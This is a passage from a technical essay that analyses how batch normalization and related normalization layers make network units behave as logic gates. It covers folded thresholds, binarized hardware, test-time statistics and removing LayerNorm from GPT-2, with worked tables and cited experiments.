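| 0 | 0 | −0.41 → 0 | 2.41 → 1 | −1 → 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.41 → 1 | −0.41 → 0 | −1 → 0 |

The OR and NAND units have identical weights and β, and differ only in the sign of γ. If both had a positive γ, they would be the same gate, and the third unit could not compute XOR.

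Batch normalization learns a separate γ for each unit, so it can produce such a mixture. The networks with explicit negation in *Learning Digital Circuits* apparently could not produce one. Hard negation reversed every unit. Agrawal and Karlupia describe soft negation as giving combinations of OR and NOR layers, which implies that each value of α applied to a whole layer. In both cases, all paths to an output pass through the same number of inversions, so each output could only rise or only fall as pixel values increased.

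### How often γ is negative in trained networks

There is little evidence on whether trained networks use a negative γ. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) provide the clearest measurement in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*. They trained some residual networks, a type of deep image classifier, by adjusting all the parameters, and others by adjusting only γ and β while every other weight kept its random starting value. They placed normalization before the activation and started each γ at a random value between 0 and 1, so any negative γ had crossed zero during training.

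The 110-layer network classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection. With all its parameters trained, it reached 93.3% accuracy, and 95% of its γ values were positive. With only γ and β trained, it reached 69.5% accuracy, and 25% of its γ values were negative. Frankle and colleagues give more figures for this network and for a 101-layer one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

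| Network | Parameters trained | Mean of γ | Standard deviation of γ | γ within 0.01 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers | all | 0.27 | 0.21 | 4% |
| 110 layers | only γ and β | 0.20 | 0.48 | 27% |
| 101 layers | all | 0.14 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 101 layers | only γ and β | 0.05 | 0.26 | 33% |

The last column matters because a tiny negative γ leaves the normalized value almost constant at β rather than really inverting it. Frankle and colleagues set all γ values within 0.01 of zero to zero, and accuracy did not change. Some of the negative values may therefore belong to features that training had switched off, so 5% and 25% are upper limits on the share of units that γ usefully inverts.

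For an ordinary network, the 5% figure is evidence against the general claim that batch normalization turns units into NOR gates, but it is weaker evidence about the 2019 networks. Ordinary weights can be negative, so there is little need for a negative γ. *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) proves that any non-zero γ leaves the range of functions a network can approximate unchanged, because the next layer's weights and the shift β can absorb it. The weights in the 2019 networks are restricted to 0 and 1, so they cannot absorb a minus sign.

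The runs that trained only γ and β are somewhat closer to the 2019 case, because in both, training could not make a weight negative. The share of negative γ values was five times as high in these runs, which suggests that training uses negative γ more when it has no other way to reverse a signal. But the frozen random weights already included negative ones, unlike the weights in *Learning Digital Circuits*. Networks with 0/1 weights could plausibly have an even larger share of negative γ, but nobody seems to have counted.

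### Classifiers compare outputs

The limits above apply to each output separately. A digit classifier chooses the class with the highest of its ten outputs, and the difference between two outputs can fall even when both rise. For example, suppose the first output is A OR B and the second is (A AND B) + 0.5. Neither falls when an input rises. The second output is higher on (0,0), by 0.5 to 0, and on (1,1), by 1.5 to 1. The first is higher on (0,1) and (1,0), by 1 to 0.5. Choosing the higher output therefore computes XOR.

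Wang and colleagues say that their classification results extend easily to problems with several classes. This example shows that the extension fails if the network chooses the class with the highest output.

The trick works for any classifier of images whose pixels are 0 or 1. Adding a constant c times the number of active pixels to every class score leaves the highest score the highest. If c is at least as large as the biggest drop that switching on one pixel can cause in any original score, then switching on a pixel never lowers any of the new scores. In principle, a classifier can therefore make the same predictions with all its outputs monotone, though it may need a much larger network.

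Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, use a related construction on trained ReLU networks. It relies on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Applying this layer by layer splits a network into two monotone networks whose difference equals the original output. Zimmermann and Loho also trained models on MNIST directly as a difference of two monotone networks, with batch normalization parameters also kept non-negative. For one of the two architectures they tried, these models were slightly more accurate than the single-network versions. Negative values of γ were unnecessary because the final subtraction supplied the minus sign.

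The accuracy lost to monotone outputs in practice seems to depend heavily on network size. In *Random-mapped intensity optical neural network* (2026), an optical classifier computes each class score from many random features of the input, and the physics allows only non-negative weights. With few features, this classifier was less accurate than a version with unrestricted weights. As the number of features grew, the two converged at about 98% accuracy, because only the differences between class scores matter.

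*Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network* (2025) reports a simulation of a small conventional network with 100 units on MNIST. When all weights had to be positive, its accuracy fell from about 97.5% to about 60%, far below the 93% of a linear model. The simulation did not isolate the cause, and training difficulties could explain part of the loss. Still, the result shows that being able to compare outputs doesn't guarantee that training will find a good monotone solution.

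Some designers supply the missing negative signs elsewhere in the network. *Training End-to-End Analog Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (2020) simulates circuits whose weights are electrical conductances, which cannot be negative. For MNIST, the network receives every pixel twice, once unchanged and once inverted. It also has two output nodes per digit and subtracts one from the other before choosing the highest result. *Learning Digital Circuits* describes neither addition.

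### A possible reason for the accuracy gap

Soft negation gave all the units in a layer the same sign, while batch normalization could give neighbouring units different signs. This may help explain why soft negation reached 86.0% on MNIST and batch normalization reached 96.7%. The lack of mixed signs would not make the task impossible, because a classifier compares its outputs. But the network might need many more units to make the same distinctions, or good solutions might be harder to find.

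This explanation is untested, and the loss of centring and rescaling could still account for the whole gap. Sartor and colleagues describe the same problem with saturated units in monotone networks that use bounded activations such as tanh and are poorly initialised.

Training the network with soft negation and a separate learned α for each unit, but without normalization, could distinguish between the two explanations. This would allow mixed signs without centring or rescaling. If accuracy rose from 86.0% most of the way to 96.7%, the missing signs would be the likely cause of the gap. If it stayed near 86.0%, centring and rescaling would be the better explanation, and negation would account for even less of what batch normalization does in these networks.

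## Which gate does a unit become once its batch statistics are fixed?

In inference mode, μ and σ are stored constants, so a unit with two-valued inputs computes one fixed gate. When batch normalization comes before the activation, as is common, the sign of γ and the folded threshold τ determine which gate a unit with given weights computes.

### The folded threshold

Let s be the unit's weighted sum, and let the activation be a sign function, which returns +1 (true) for a positive value and −1 (false) otherwise. The unit is true when

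γ(s − μ)/σ + β > 0

Since σ is positive, multiplying by it keeps the direction of the inequality:

γ(s − μ) > −σβ

The next step is to divide by γ, which reverses the inequality if γ is negative. With

τ = μ − σβ/γ

the result is:

- γ > 0: the unit is true when s > τ
- γ < 0: the unit is true when s < τ

If γ = 0, the sum drops out and the unit is constant, true if β is positive and false otherwise.

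*FINN* derives the same threshold by solving for the sum at which the normalized value is zero. Lahoud and colleagues write both cases as XNOR(s > τ, γ > 0) and stress that this gives the exact sign of the normalized value. The one exception is when s equals τ and γ is negative. The normalized value is then zero, which their sign function counts as false, but the XNOR expression returns true.

Such ties matter mainly when someone rounds the threshold. *FINN* counts zero as true, so its comparison is "at least τ" instead of "above τ". Sums are whole numbers when all weights and inputs are ±1, so *Towards Vector Optimization on Low-Dimensional Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2025), which applies the same folding to a classifier built on ±1 vectors, rounds the threshold to a whole number. With the rule "above τ", rounding down never changes the output, but rounding up can. For example, if the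 possible sums are −3, −1, 1 and 3, then 1 and 3 are above a threshold of 0.9 and still above it when it is rounded down to 0, but only 3 is above it when it is rounded up to 1.

### Six gates from one set of weights

A unit with three ±1 inputs and weights of 1 has a sum of −3 when no input is true, −1 when one is, 1 when two are and 3 when all three are. The table shows which gate the unit becomes when its threshold lies in each gap between these sums.

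| τ | γ positive: true when | Gate | γ negative: true when | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | at least one input is true | OR | no input is true | NOR |
| 0 | at least two are true | majority | at most one is true | minority |
| 2 | all three are true | AND | at most two are true | NAND |

Any other threshold in the same gap gives the same gate. If τ is below −3, every sum is above it, so the unit is always true with a positive γ and always false with a negative γ. If τ is above 3, the two outputs swap.

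Suppose that each input is true in half of the examples, independently of the others. Then μ = 0 and σ = √3 ≈ 1.73. The settings of β that produce each gate are:

| β | γ = 1 | γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| above 1.73 | always true | always true |
| 0.58 to 1.73 | OR | NAND |
| −0.58 to 0.58 | majority | minority |
| −1.73 to −0.58 | AND | NOR |
| below −1.73 | always false | always false |

A larger β makes the unit true for more input combinations, and the sign of γ determines whether true inputs push the unit toward true or false. With these balanced inputs, a unit with positive weights becomes a NOR gate only if γ and β are both negative.

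With n inputs and weights of 1, the possible sums have n gaps between them, so there are n threshold gates for each sign of γ. A positive γ gives the gate "at least k of n", where k is (τ + n)/2 rounded up. *A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (Baaj and Prade, 2026) derives the same result. If some weights are −1, the gate counts the inputs that have the same sign as their weights.

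OR and AND are the extremes of this range, and they are hard to reach when a unit has many inputs. For ten independent inputs that are each true half the time, σ is 3.16, and a unit with positive γ is an OR only if β/γ is between 2.53 and 3.16. For 2,048 such inputs, the ratio would have to be about 45. More moderate values of β/γ give a gate such as "at least 1,000 of 2,048", which is a definite rule that a person would not find informative.

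Batch normalization also cannot change how much one input counts relative to another. A unit with weights 2, 1 and 1 on inputs A, B and C has sums from −4 to 4 in steps of two. As τ rises, with a positive γ, the unit computes:

- τ = −3: A or B or C
- τ = −1: A, or both B and C
- τ = 1: A, and at least one of B and C
- τ = 3: A and B and C

In every gate on this list, A counts for at least as much as B, so the rule "B, or both A and C" would require different weights. Across all choices of μ, σ, γ and β, the unit with three equal weights can compute six gates and two constants, or 8 of the 256 functions of three inputs.

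### When the threshold equals the mean

If β = 0, the formula reduces to τ = μ, so the unit compares each sum with the average sum. Training usually starts with β = 0. Binarized networks that keep γ = 1 and β = 0 also use this threshold, and *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) describes keeping these values as the typical simplification.

The threshold depends on the stored mean, so how often the inputs are true determines which gate the unit becomes. If each of three inputs is true in 10% of examples, the mean of the sum is −2.4 and the unit is an OR. At 50% the mean is 0 and the unit is a majority gate, and at 90% the mean is 2.4 and it is an AND. In general, a unit with n equally common inputs is an OR if each is true in less than 1/n of the examples, and an AND if each is true in more than 1 − 1/n. Normalization after the activation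 led to the same rule for the next unit.

With β = 0, a unit's output must vary over the batch that supplies its mean, unless all its sums are equal, because some sums lie above the mean and others below it. *PiC-BNN* (2026), which describes a chip for binarized networks, similarly calls batch normalization essential to these networks' accuracy because it ensures that units output both +1 and −1.

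The flat surface that separates a unit's true inputs from its false ones lies where s = τ. *Batch Normalization Explained* analyses the case γ = 1 and β = 0, where the surfaces of all the units in a layer pass through the average of the batch's inputs. *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends this to learned values of γ and β. It shows that each surface is parallel to one through the average point, at a distance proportional to β/γ and to the spread of the batch in the direction of the weights. The unit's original bias doesn't affect the surface's position. This offset corresponds to the difference between τ and μ, which is −σβ/γ.

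Qi and colleagues also prove that for any weights in a layer without batch normalization, some choice of biases leaves no switching surface in a small region around the data, so every unit in the layer stays on one side of its threshold there. Batch normalization prevents this as long as β/γ is small enough given the spread of the batch. In networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (a collection of small photographs), they found that switching surfaces crossed the neighbourhood of the data more often with batch normalization than without it.

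These results apply to training mode. Qi and colleagues point out that in inference mode, normalization only changes the weights and biases and doesn't let a unit compute any new functions. The difference is therefore in which gates a unit is likely to learn during training.

### The threshold in working hardware

*FINN* builds binarized networks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a designer can reconfigure. For 16-bit sums, batch normalization followed by a sign function takes 2 multiplier blocks, 55 flip-flops (one-bit memories) and 40 lookup tables (small programmable truth tables). Comparing each sum with a threshold instead takes only 6 lookup tables and doesn't change the network's output. The designer computes the threshold once, before building the circuit.

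On MNIST, *FINN* reports an error of 1.32% for a binarized network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units, against 0.97% for a network of the same shape with ordinary decimal numbers. The images were also two-valued, so every hidden unit was exactly a threshold gate. *Learning Digital Circuits* used the same layer sizes and reported an error of 3.3% with weights of 0 and 1. A network made entirely of threshold gates can evidently classify handwritten digits well. But the units in *FINN* take 784 or 2,048 inputs each, while those in *Learning Digital Circuits* average between 5 and 14, so the more accurate network is much harder to read.

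Gate logic also simplifies max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring sums. If pooling comes before normalization and γ is positive, the output is true when the largest sum is above τ, which happens exactly when at least one sum is. *FINN* therefore replaces max-pooling with an OR of the separate outputs. If γ is negative, the largest sum must be below τ, so every sum must be, and the OR becomes an AND.

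Recent designs still fold the parameters in this way. *PiC-BNN* counts the inputs that match their weights and adds one constant per unit in place of batch normalization. *DBNN* (2026), a circuit that classifies electrical pulses recorded from nerve cells, gives each of the 256 units in its first layer its own threshold. The folding works for any weighted sum, but those units are not logic gates, because a gate needs two-valued inputs and their 16 inputs are 8-bit numbers.

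In *Sparsifying Binary Networks*, Schiavone and Zuluaga (2022) apply the threshold to networks whose stored weights are 0 and 1, the values that Agrawal and Karlupia used. After training, they store each unit's threshold and the direction of its comparison, which depends on the signs of the batch normalization parameters. A unit can therefore compute NOR without negative weights.

However, the 0s and 1s in their networks stand for two learned values per layer, and the lower value need not be zero. When it isn't, an input with a stored weight of 0 still contributes to the sum. Schiavone and Zuluaga handle this by adding to each threshold a term proportional to the sum of all the layer's inputs. The cut-off for the connected inputs then varies from example to example, so the unit is a gate over all the layer's inputs, rather than the connected ones alone, unless the lower value is zero.

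### ReLU units have a threshold but a graded output

With ReLU in place of the sign function, the same τ determines when the unit is on. Substituting τ into the batch normalization formula gives the output

max(0, γ(s − τ)/σ)

When γ is positive, the unit's output is zero up to the threshold and then rises in proportion to the distance from it. The table gives the outputs of the three-input unit with σ = 1.73 and γ = ±1.

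| Gate | γ | τ | None true | One true | Two true | Three true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 2.89 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| AND | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| NOR | −1 | −2 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minority | −1 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| NAND | −1 | 2 | 2.89 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0 |

The OR unit's output is five times as large with three true inputs as with one, so the next layer receives a count of the true inputs as well as a truth value. Reading the unit as a gate leaves out that count. An AND or NOR unit is on for only one combination of inputs, so its output has a single positive level, whatever the weights. If trained ReLU units really were NOR gates over two-valued inputs, reading them as gates would lose no information.

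The threshold is fixed only if nothing comes between normalization and the activation. A residual network adds values from an earlier layer at the end of each block, after normalization and before ReLU. If the added value is r and γ is positive, the unit is on when s is above τ − σr/γ, which varies between examples because r does. Frankle and colleagues note that such a unit can be on even if γ is zero.

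### Is there a correct threshold?

Fan (2017), in *Revisit Fuzzy Neural Network*, argues that batch normalization approximates a particular bias that one can calculate directly. The starting point is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of 0s and 1s differ. Fan extends it to real numbers by defining the distance between an input x and its weight w as

x + w − 2xw

For 0s and 1s, this is 1 if x and w differ and 0 if they agree, which is XOR. Adding up the distances over all the inputs and multiplying by −½ gives

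Σwx − ½(Σw + Σx)

A unit that computes a weighted sum plus a bias measures how closely its input matches its weights when the bias is −½(Σw + Σx). Fan conjectures that batch normalization helps training because it learns to approximate this bias. In the same framework, ReLU switches the unit on when the average distance between input and weights is below 0.5.

For two-valued inputs and weights, Fan's bias makes every unit a majority gate, which is true when more than half of the inputs match their weights. Batch normalization gives the same gate if β = 0 and the inputs match their weights half the time on average. If matches are rare, the gate is closer to OR, and a learned β can move the threshold anywhere. Fan's bias also depends on the example through Σx. Subtracting ½Σx from the weighted sum is the same as subtracting ½ from every weight, which a fixed threshold cannot do, so batch normalization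 in inference mode could match Fan's bias only on average.

The direct evidence for the conjecture comes from the first layer of one MNIST network. Fan compared the outputs under batch normalization with those under the calculated bias, averaged over 64 filters (units that each scan the image for one pattern), during 30 passes through the training data and found a correlation of 0.97. The averages can move together during training even if individual units behave differently, so this correlation does not show that the two methods give units the same thresholds.

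Fan also trained networks with the calculated bias instead of batch normalization. A four-layer network reached 99.0% accuracy on MNIST and learned about as fast as one with batch normalization. A six-layer network, using an activation that Fan adapted to the framework, reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10. The calculated bias can therefore replace batch normalization in some small networks, but these results do not show that the two do the same thing. In the published NIPS reviews of *Revisit Fuzzy Neural Network* (2017), one reviewer was "still very confused about its contribution" and found the explanation of batch normalization very brief.

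### Training only γ and β

Frankle and colleagues trained only γ and β and left all other weights random, including those in the output layer. Training could set each unit's threshold, the direction of its comparison and the size of its output, but not which inputs mattered. A 110-layer network trained this way reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with γ and β making up about 8,300 of its 1.7 million parameters, or 0.48%.

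Accuracy rose as the networks grew deeper or wider and had more random units to choose from. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the five that the network scores highest.

| Network | Data | Accuracy with only γ and β trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14 layers | CIFAR-10 | 48% |
| 14 layers, 32 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | 73% |
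| 866 layers | CIFAR-10 | 82% |
| 50 layers | ImageNet | 17% (top-5) |
| 200 layers | ImageNet | 32% (top-5) |

The frozen output layer accounts for part of the shortfall on ImageNet. When Frankle and colleagues trained it as well, top-5 accuracy rose to as much as 57%. Training only the output layer of the 200-layer network gave 2.7%.

To test whether any equally small set of parameters would do as well as γ and β, they instead trained two randomly chosen weights in each channel (a group of units that share one set of weights). Accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and never exceeded 4% on ImageNet. Matching the accuracy from training γ and β on CIFAR-10 took between 8 and 16 trained weights per channel.

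The networks learned, in part, to disable some of their units. Between 28% and 39% of the ReLU activations were zero for more than 99% of the test images. When Frankle and colleagues trained all the parameters, at most 10% of activations were zero this often on CIFAR-10, and at most 2% on ImageNet. The formula for τ suggests how this happens. As γ approaches zero with β fixed at a negative value, σβ/γ grows in magnitude without limit, so the threshold moves beyond every sum that occurs and the unit stays off.

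These networks have real-valued inputs, and Frankle and colleagues did not try to read any unit as a gate. Their experiment also changes more than thresholds, since a larger γ increases a unit's effect on the next layer. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams and Ryoo, 2024) isolates the threshold by training only the biases. It gives theoretical and numerical evidence that a network with fixed random weights can then approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs.

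*Batch Normalization Is Sufficient for Universal Function Approximation in CNNs* (Burkholz, 2024) proves a related result for image networks in which only the normalization parameters change. Such a network can reproduce a target network if it has at least as many random features as the target has weights. That number can be very large, and neither result guarantees that training will find the right settings.

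## Does the same unit compute a different gate on different data?

In training mode, the same unit can compute different gates on different batches, because its folded threshold contains the batch mean μ. In inference mode, the stored averages keep the gate fixed, but a gate that suited the training data may give the next layer almost no information about data with different statistics.

### One example in two batches

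With γ = 1 and β = 0, the earlier unit with three ±1 inputs and weights of 1 has a threshold equal to the mean of its sums. If each input is true in one sixth of the examples, the threshold is −2 and the unit is an OR, but if each is true in five sixths, the threshold is +2 and the unit is an AND.

The table gives a batch of six examples for each case. Both batches contain the example in which only A is true.

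| True inputs in each example | Sums | μ | Output when only A is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; none; none; none | −1, −1, −1, −3, −3, −3 | −2 | true |
| A; B and C; all; all; all; all | −1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | false |

The two gates give different outputs on six of the eight input combinations, all those with one or two true inputs. A learned β cannot make the gates the same. If the inputs are independent, σ is 1.29 in both cases, so β moves both thresholds by the same amount and they stay 4 apart, while each gate corresponds to a range of thresholds only 2 wide. With γ = −1, the same change of data turns a NOR into a NAND. No change of data can turn the OR into a NOR, because that requires a negative γ.

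### When the data shift and the averages do not

Suppose the unit was trained on the first kind of data, where the inputs are independent, and now computes an OR in inference mode. The OR was true for 42% of the training examples. It is true for 99.5% of the second kind of data, so the unit's output barely varies there. Recomputing batch normalization's mean on the new data turns the unit into an AND, which is true for 58% of those examples.

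Whether the AND is better depends on why the data changed. If a miscalibrated sensor now reports "true" too easily, a stricter gate is a sensible correction. If the inputs are fault alarms and there really are more faults, the AND misses every case where only one or two alarms sound.

Recomputing the mean and standard deviation fully corrects for one kind of shift, which multiplies every sum by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each. The new mean and standard deviation cancel the change, much as they did in the 2019 weight-invariance test, so the normalized values stay the same.

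Stored averages can also fit badly without a shift in the data. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) points out that a network uses one shared set of statistics to normalize every kind of data it trained on. If half the training batches were of the first kind above and half were of the second, the unit was an OR in one half and an AND in the other. The stored mean is then 0, so in inference mode the unit is a majority gate, which it never was during training.

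### Recomputing the statistics on new images

In 2020, two groups tested how much accuracy a trained image classifier regains when batch normalization uses statistics from the test images. The weights, γ and β stay fixed. This is the simplest form of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network to the unlabelled data it receives in use.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested networks on ImageNet-C in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. ImageNet-C contains 50,000 ImageNet photographs altered by 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. A standard 50-layer residual network classified 39.2% of these images correctly with its stored statistics, and 50.7% with statistics computed from all the images with the same corruption and severity. All 25 architectures tested improved. Because new statistics alone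 recovered so much accuracy, they argue that the corrupted images must still contain the features the network relies on.

They also blended the stored and new means, giving the stored mean the weight of N examples against the n new ones:

μ = (N · μ_stored + n · μ_new) / (N + n)

The variances blend in the same way. Blending gave 48.6% accuracy with batches of only eight images. With N = 16 and new examples whose mean is +2, the three-input unit remains an OR for up to 5 new examples, is a majority gate for 6 to 47, and becomes an AND at 48.

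The gains disappeared when the images in a batch did not all have the same shift. The table gives the 50-layer network's error on three further test sets.

| Test images | Stored statistics | Recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Artistic renditions of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-R) | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| Objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet-C with all corruptions and severities shuffled together | 61.1% | 60.9% |

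The error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. New thresholds help little when the weights respond to the wrong features.

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, found similar gains on ImageNet-C, but accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNet-v2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. The stored averages still described these images well, so recomputing them replaced a good estimate with a noisier one. Recomputing also did worse than using the stored averages in a network trained on 300 million additional images.

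In another test, they took the statistics from the first batch of each corrupted set and reused them for all its later batches. With the statistics fixed, the network's output for one image no longer depended on the others in its batch. Performance was only marginally worse than with fresh statistics for every batch, so most of the benefit came from having statistics for the right kind of data.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) replicated the pattern with one classifier on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using 15 corruptions at five severities and batches of 200. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points on average, and from 56.5% to 79.6% at the highest severity. It lowered accuracy in 7 of the 75 conditions, all with mild or moderate changes such as slight fog or extra brightness, where the original network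 was already at least 90% accurate. The largest gain reported for a single condition was on severe impulse noise, from 27.1% to 63.7%.

### Small and one-sided batches

In the extreme case of a batch of one, the mean in a fully connected layer equals the unit's own sum, so s − μ is zero and the unit outputs the constant β whatever the input. Image networks avoid this because they average over all positions in the image as well as over examples, so even one image supplies many values.

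Slightly larger batches give the right gate most of the time. If the three inputs are independent and each is true with probability one sixth, the unit should be an OR, but it isn't when the batch mean happens to be −1 or more. That happens in 26% of batches of two, 13% of batches of four, 3.5% of batches of eight, and fewer than one in a thousand batches of 32.

The experiments on images show a similar dependence on batch size, though the numbers aren't directly comparable. Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images to beat the stored statistics when they used the batch's statistics without blending in the stored ones, and accuracy levelled off between 16 and 32 images. Guha Majumdar and Saha measured 82.3% accuracy with batches of 32 and 83.6% with batches of 512, against 68.5% with stored statistics. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that also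 retrains γ and β on the test images. With batch normalization, accuracy fell severely for batches smaller than eight. It was steadier with group and layer normalization, which compute their statistics within each example.

An unbalanced batch does more damage than a small one, and making it larger doesn't help. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) explains that when test images arrive in long runs of one class, the batch statistics describe that class instead of the shift. Subtracting the mean removes whatever the images in a batch have in common, which in a batch of dogs includes much of what distinguishes them from cats.

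*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) evaluates a method that combines batch statistics with image flipping, using a classifier trained on photographs and tested on other kinds of pictures. Accuracy was 58.5% with batches of 16 and 59.9% with batches of 128, so batch size made little difference in that range. When the images arrived grouped by class, accuracy dropped to 22.6%, compared with about 50.9% for the unadapted network.

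These experiments measure accuracy or the reliability of a network's confidence, not which gate a unit computes, and the networks' inputs are not two-valued. The closest to direct evidence comes from Nado and colleagues, who recorded the values between batch normalization and the activation, where the sign determines whether a ReLU unit is on. With stored statistics, corrupted images pushed these values outside the range they had covered in training, and recomputing the statistics brought them largely back. Because the recordings average over positions in the image, they show that the totals moved relative to the thresholds, but not which input combinations crossed them.

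### Naming the data along with the gate

Anyone who assigns a gate to a unit with batch normalization should first choose a fixed set of statistics and say which data they come from. A complete claim would be "This unit is an OR with the averages stored at the end of training," which another person can check. If someone later recomputes the averages for new data, they need to work out the gate again.

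In PyTorch's training mode, each batch updates the stored averages even if nobody is adjusting the weights, so a researcher who forgets to switch to evaluation mode can accidentally change the gate while probing it. Suppose the researcher probes the OR unit this way with data whose mean is +2. At the default rate of 10% per batch, three batches turn the stored gate into a majority gate and fourteen turn it into an AND.

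New statistics can also make a network less accurate on old data. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) describes classifiers that recognize gestures from the muscles' electrical signals, which vary between recording sessions. As the current session's statistics replaced the original ones, errors on the other sessions increased.

### Normalization inside a single example

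Current language models mostly avoid batch statistics. They are transformers, networks that represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a long list of numbers. LayerNorm, which is common in transformers, uses the same formula as batch normalization but takes μ and σ over the numbers in one token's list. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, and divides by the root mean square (the square root of the average squared value). In both, the other texts in a batch do not affect the result, so the gate cannot change from batch to batch. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), batch normalization performs worse in language models because its statistics differ between training and inference.

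The scaling still depends on the input. Suppose that a unit with weights wᵢ and bias b reads the output of LayerNorm, and leave out LayerNorm's own scale and shift. The unit's total is positive when

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ) > −bσ

The weights can absorb the subtraction of μ, because μ is a fixed combination of the inputs, but the cut-off −bσ still varies from token to token unless b is zero.

The effect on a gate can be large. For example, suppose a unit applies RMSNorm to eight inputs, each 0 or 1, then gives two of them, A and B, weights of 1 and the other six weights of 0, and adds a bias of −1.5. The table shows the unit's totals.

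| Other inputs on | Only A or only B on | Both on | Gate over A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.50 | OR |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.33 | OR |
| 3 | −0.09 | 1.03 | AND |
| 6 | −0.43 | 0.50 | AND |

With both off, the total is −1.5 in every row. The unit is an OR of A and B when at most two of the other inputs are on, and an AND otherwise. Considered as a function of all eight inputs, it never changes. A step unit without normalization would compute the same function with weights of 4 on A and B, weights of −1 on the other six and a cut-off of 1.5. RMSNorm thus adds six inhibitory connections that do not appear in the list of weights, and a gate reading based only on the non-zero weights would miss them. (If the inputs are ±1 instead, the root mean square is always 1 and RMSNorm changes nothing.)

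In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and colleagues (2025) treat whole networks this way. For a fixed input, they describe many kinds of layer as multiplication by a matrix that depends on the input partly through the normalization statistics.

This dependence gives LayerNorm computing power of its own. Batch normalization in inference mode is a straight line and adds none, but LayerNorm can help a single threshold compute XOR. For ±1 inputs A and B, form the list

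A + B, −(A + B), 1, −1

Its mean is zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm both divide it by √(((A + B)² + 1)/2). The third number becomes 1.41 if A and B differ and 0.63 if they agree. A unit that turns on when this number exceeds 1 computes XOR, which no single step unit can compute directly from A and B. Baroni and colleagues cite earlier work on toy models in which LayerNorm implemented complex non-linear functions.

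### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

To test whether full-sized language models need this extra computing power, Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, an older family of models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ with a constant, its average at the moment of removal. They kept the mean subtraction and the learned scale and shift, so each LayerNorm became a linear operation that can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

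They removed one LayerNorm at a time, because replacing every σ at once ruined the models. They trained briefly between removals, for 300 to 800 steps in total, and penalized differences in σ between tokens. The table gives the resulting loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, on text that excludes symbols absent from the retraining data. To separate the effect of removal from that of retraining, they also retrained each model with LayerNorm in place.

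| Model | Original | Retrained with LayerNorm | Retrained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm had losses 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the originals, meaning they gave the correct token a probability about 2% to 9% lower on average. For the Large model, most of that increase came from the retraining. These models evidently depend little on LayerNorm's non-linearity, though longer training did not close the remaining gap.

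The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. On the unfiltered text collection, the XL model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130, because it made extremely confident wrong predictions on a very small number of passages. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

Part of the overconfidence has a known source. GPT-2 contains "confidence neurons", units in its last layers that affect all possible next tokens about equally and rely on LayerNorm to adjust the model's confidence. Replacing the output of any of three such units with its average value made predictions worse in the original Medium model but made no difference in the version without LayerNorm. The outgoing weights of these units don't show what the units do, much as the weights in the RMSNorm example don't show six connections.

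Removing LayerNorm made one interpretation method, direct logit attribution, exact. This method estimates how much a component contributes directly to the score of the next token, treating σ as fixed. In the original Small model, its error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, and without LayerNorm it was zero. A second method, attribution patching, estimates what would happen if a researcher copied an internal value from one text to another. Removing LayerNorm did not make this method more accurate, so its errors must come from other non-linear parts of the network.

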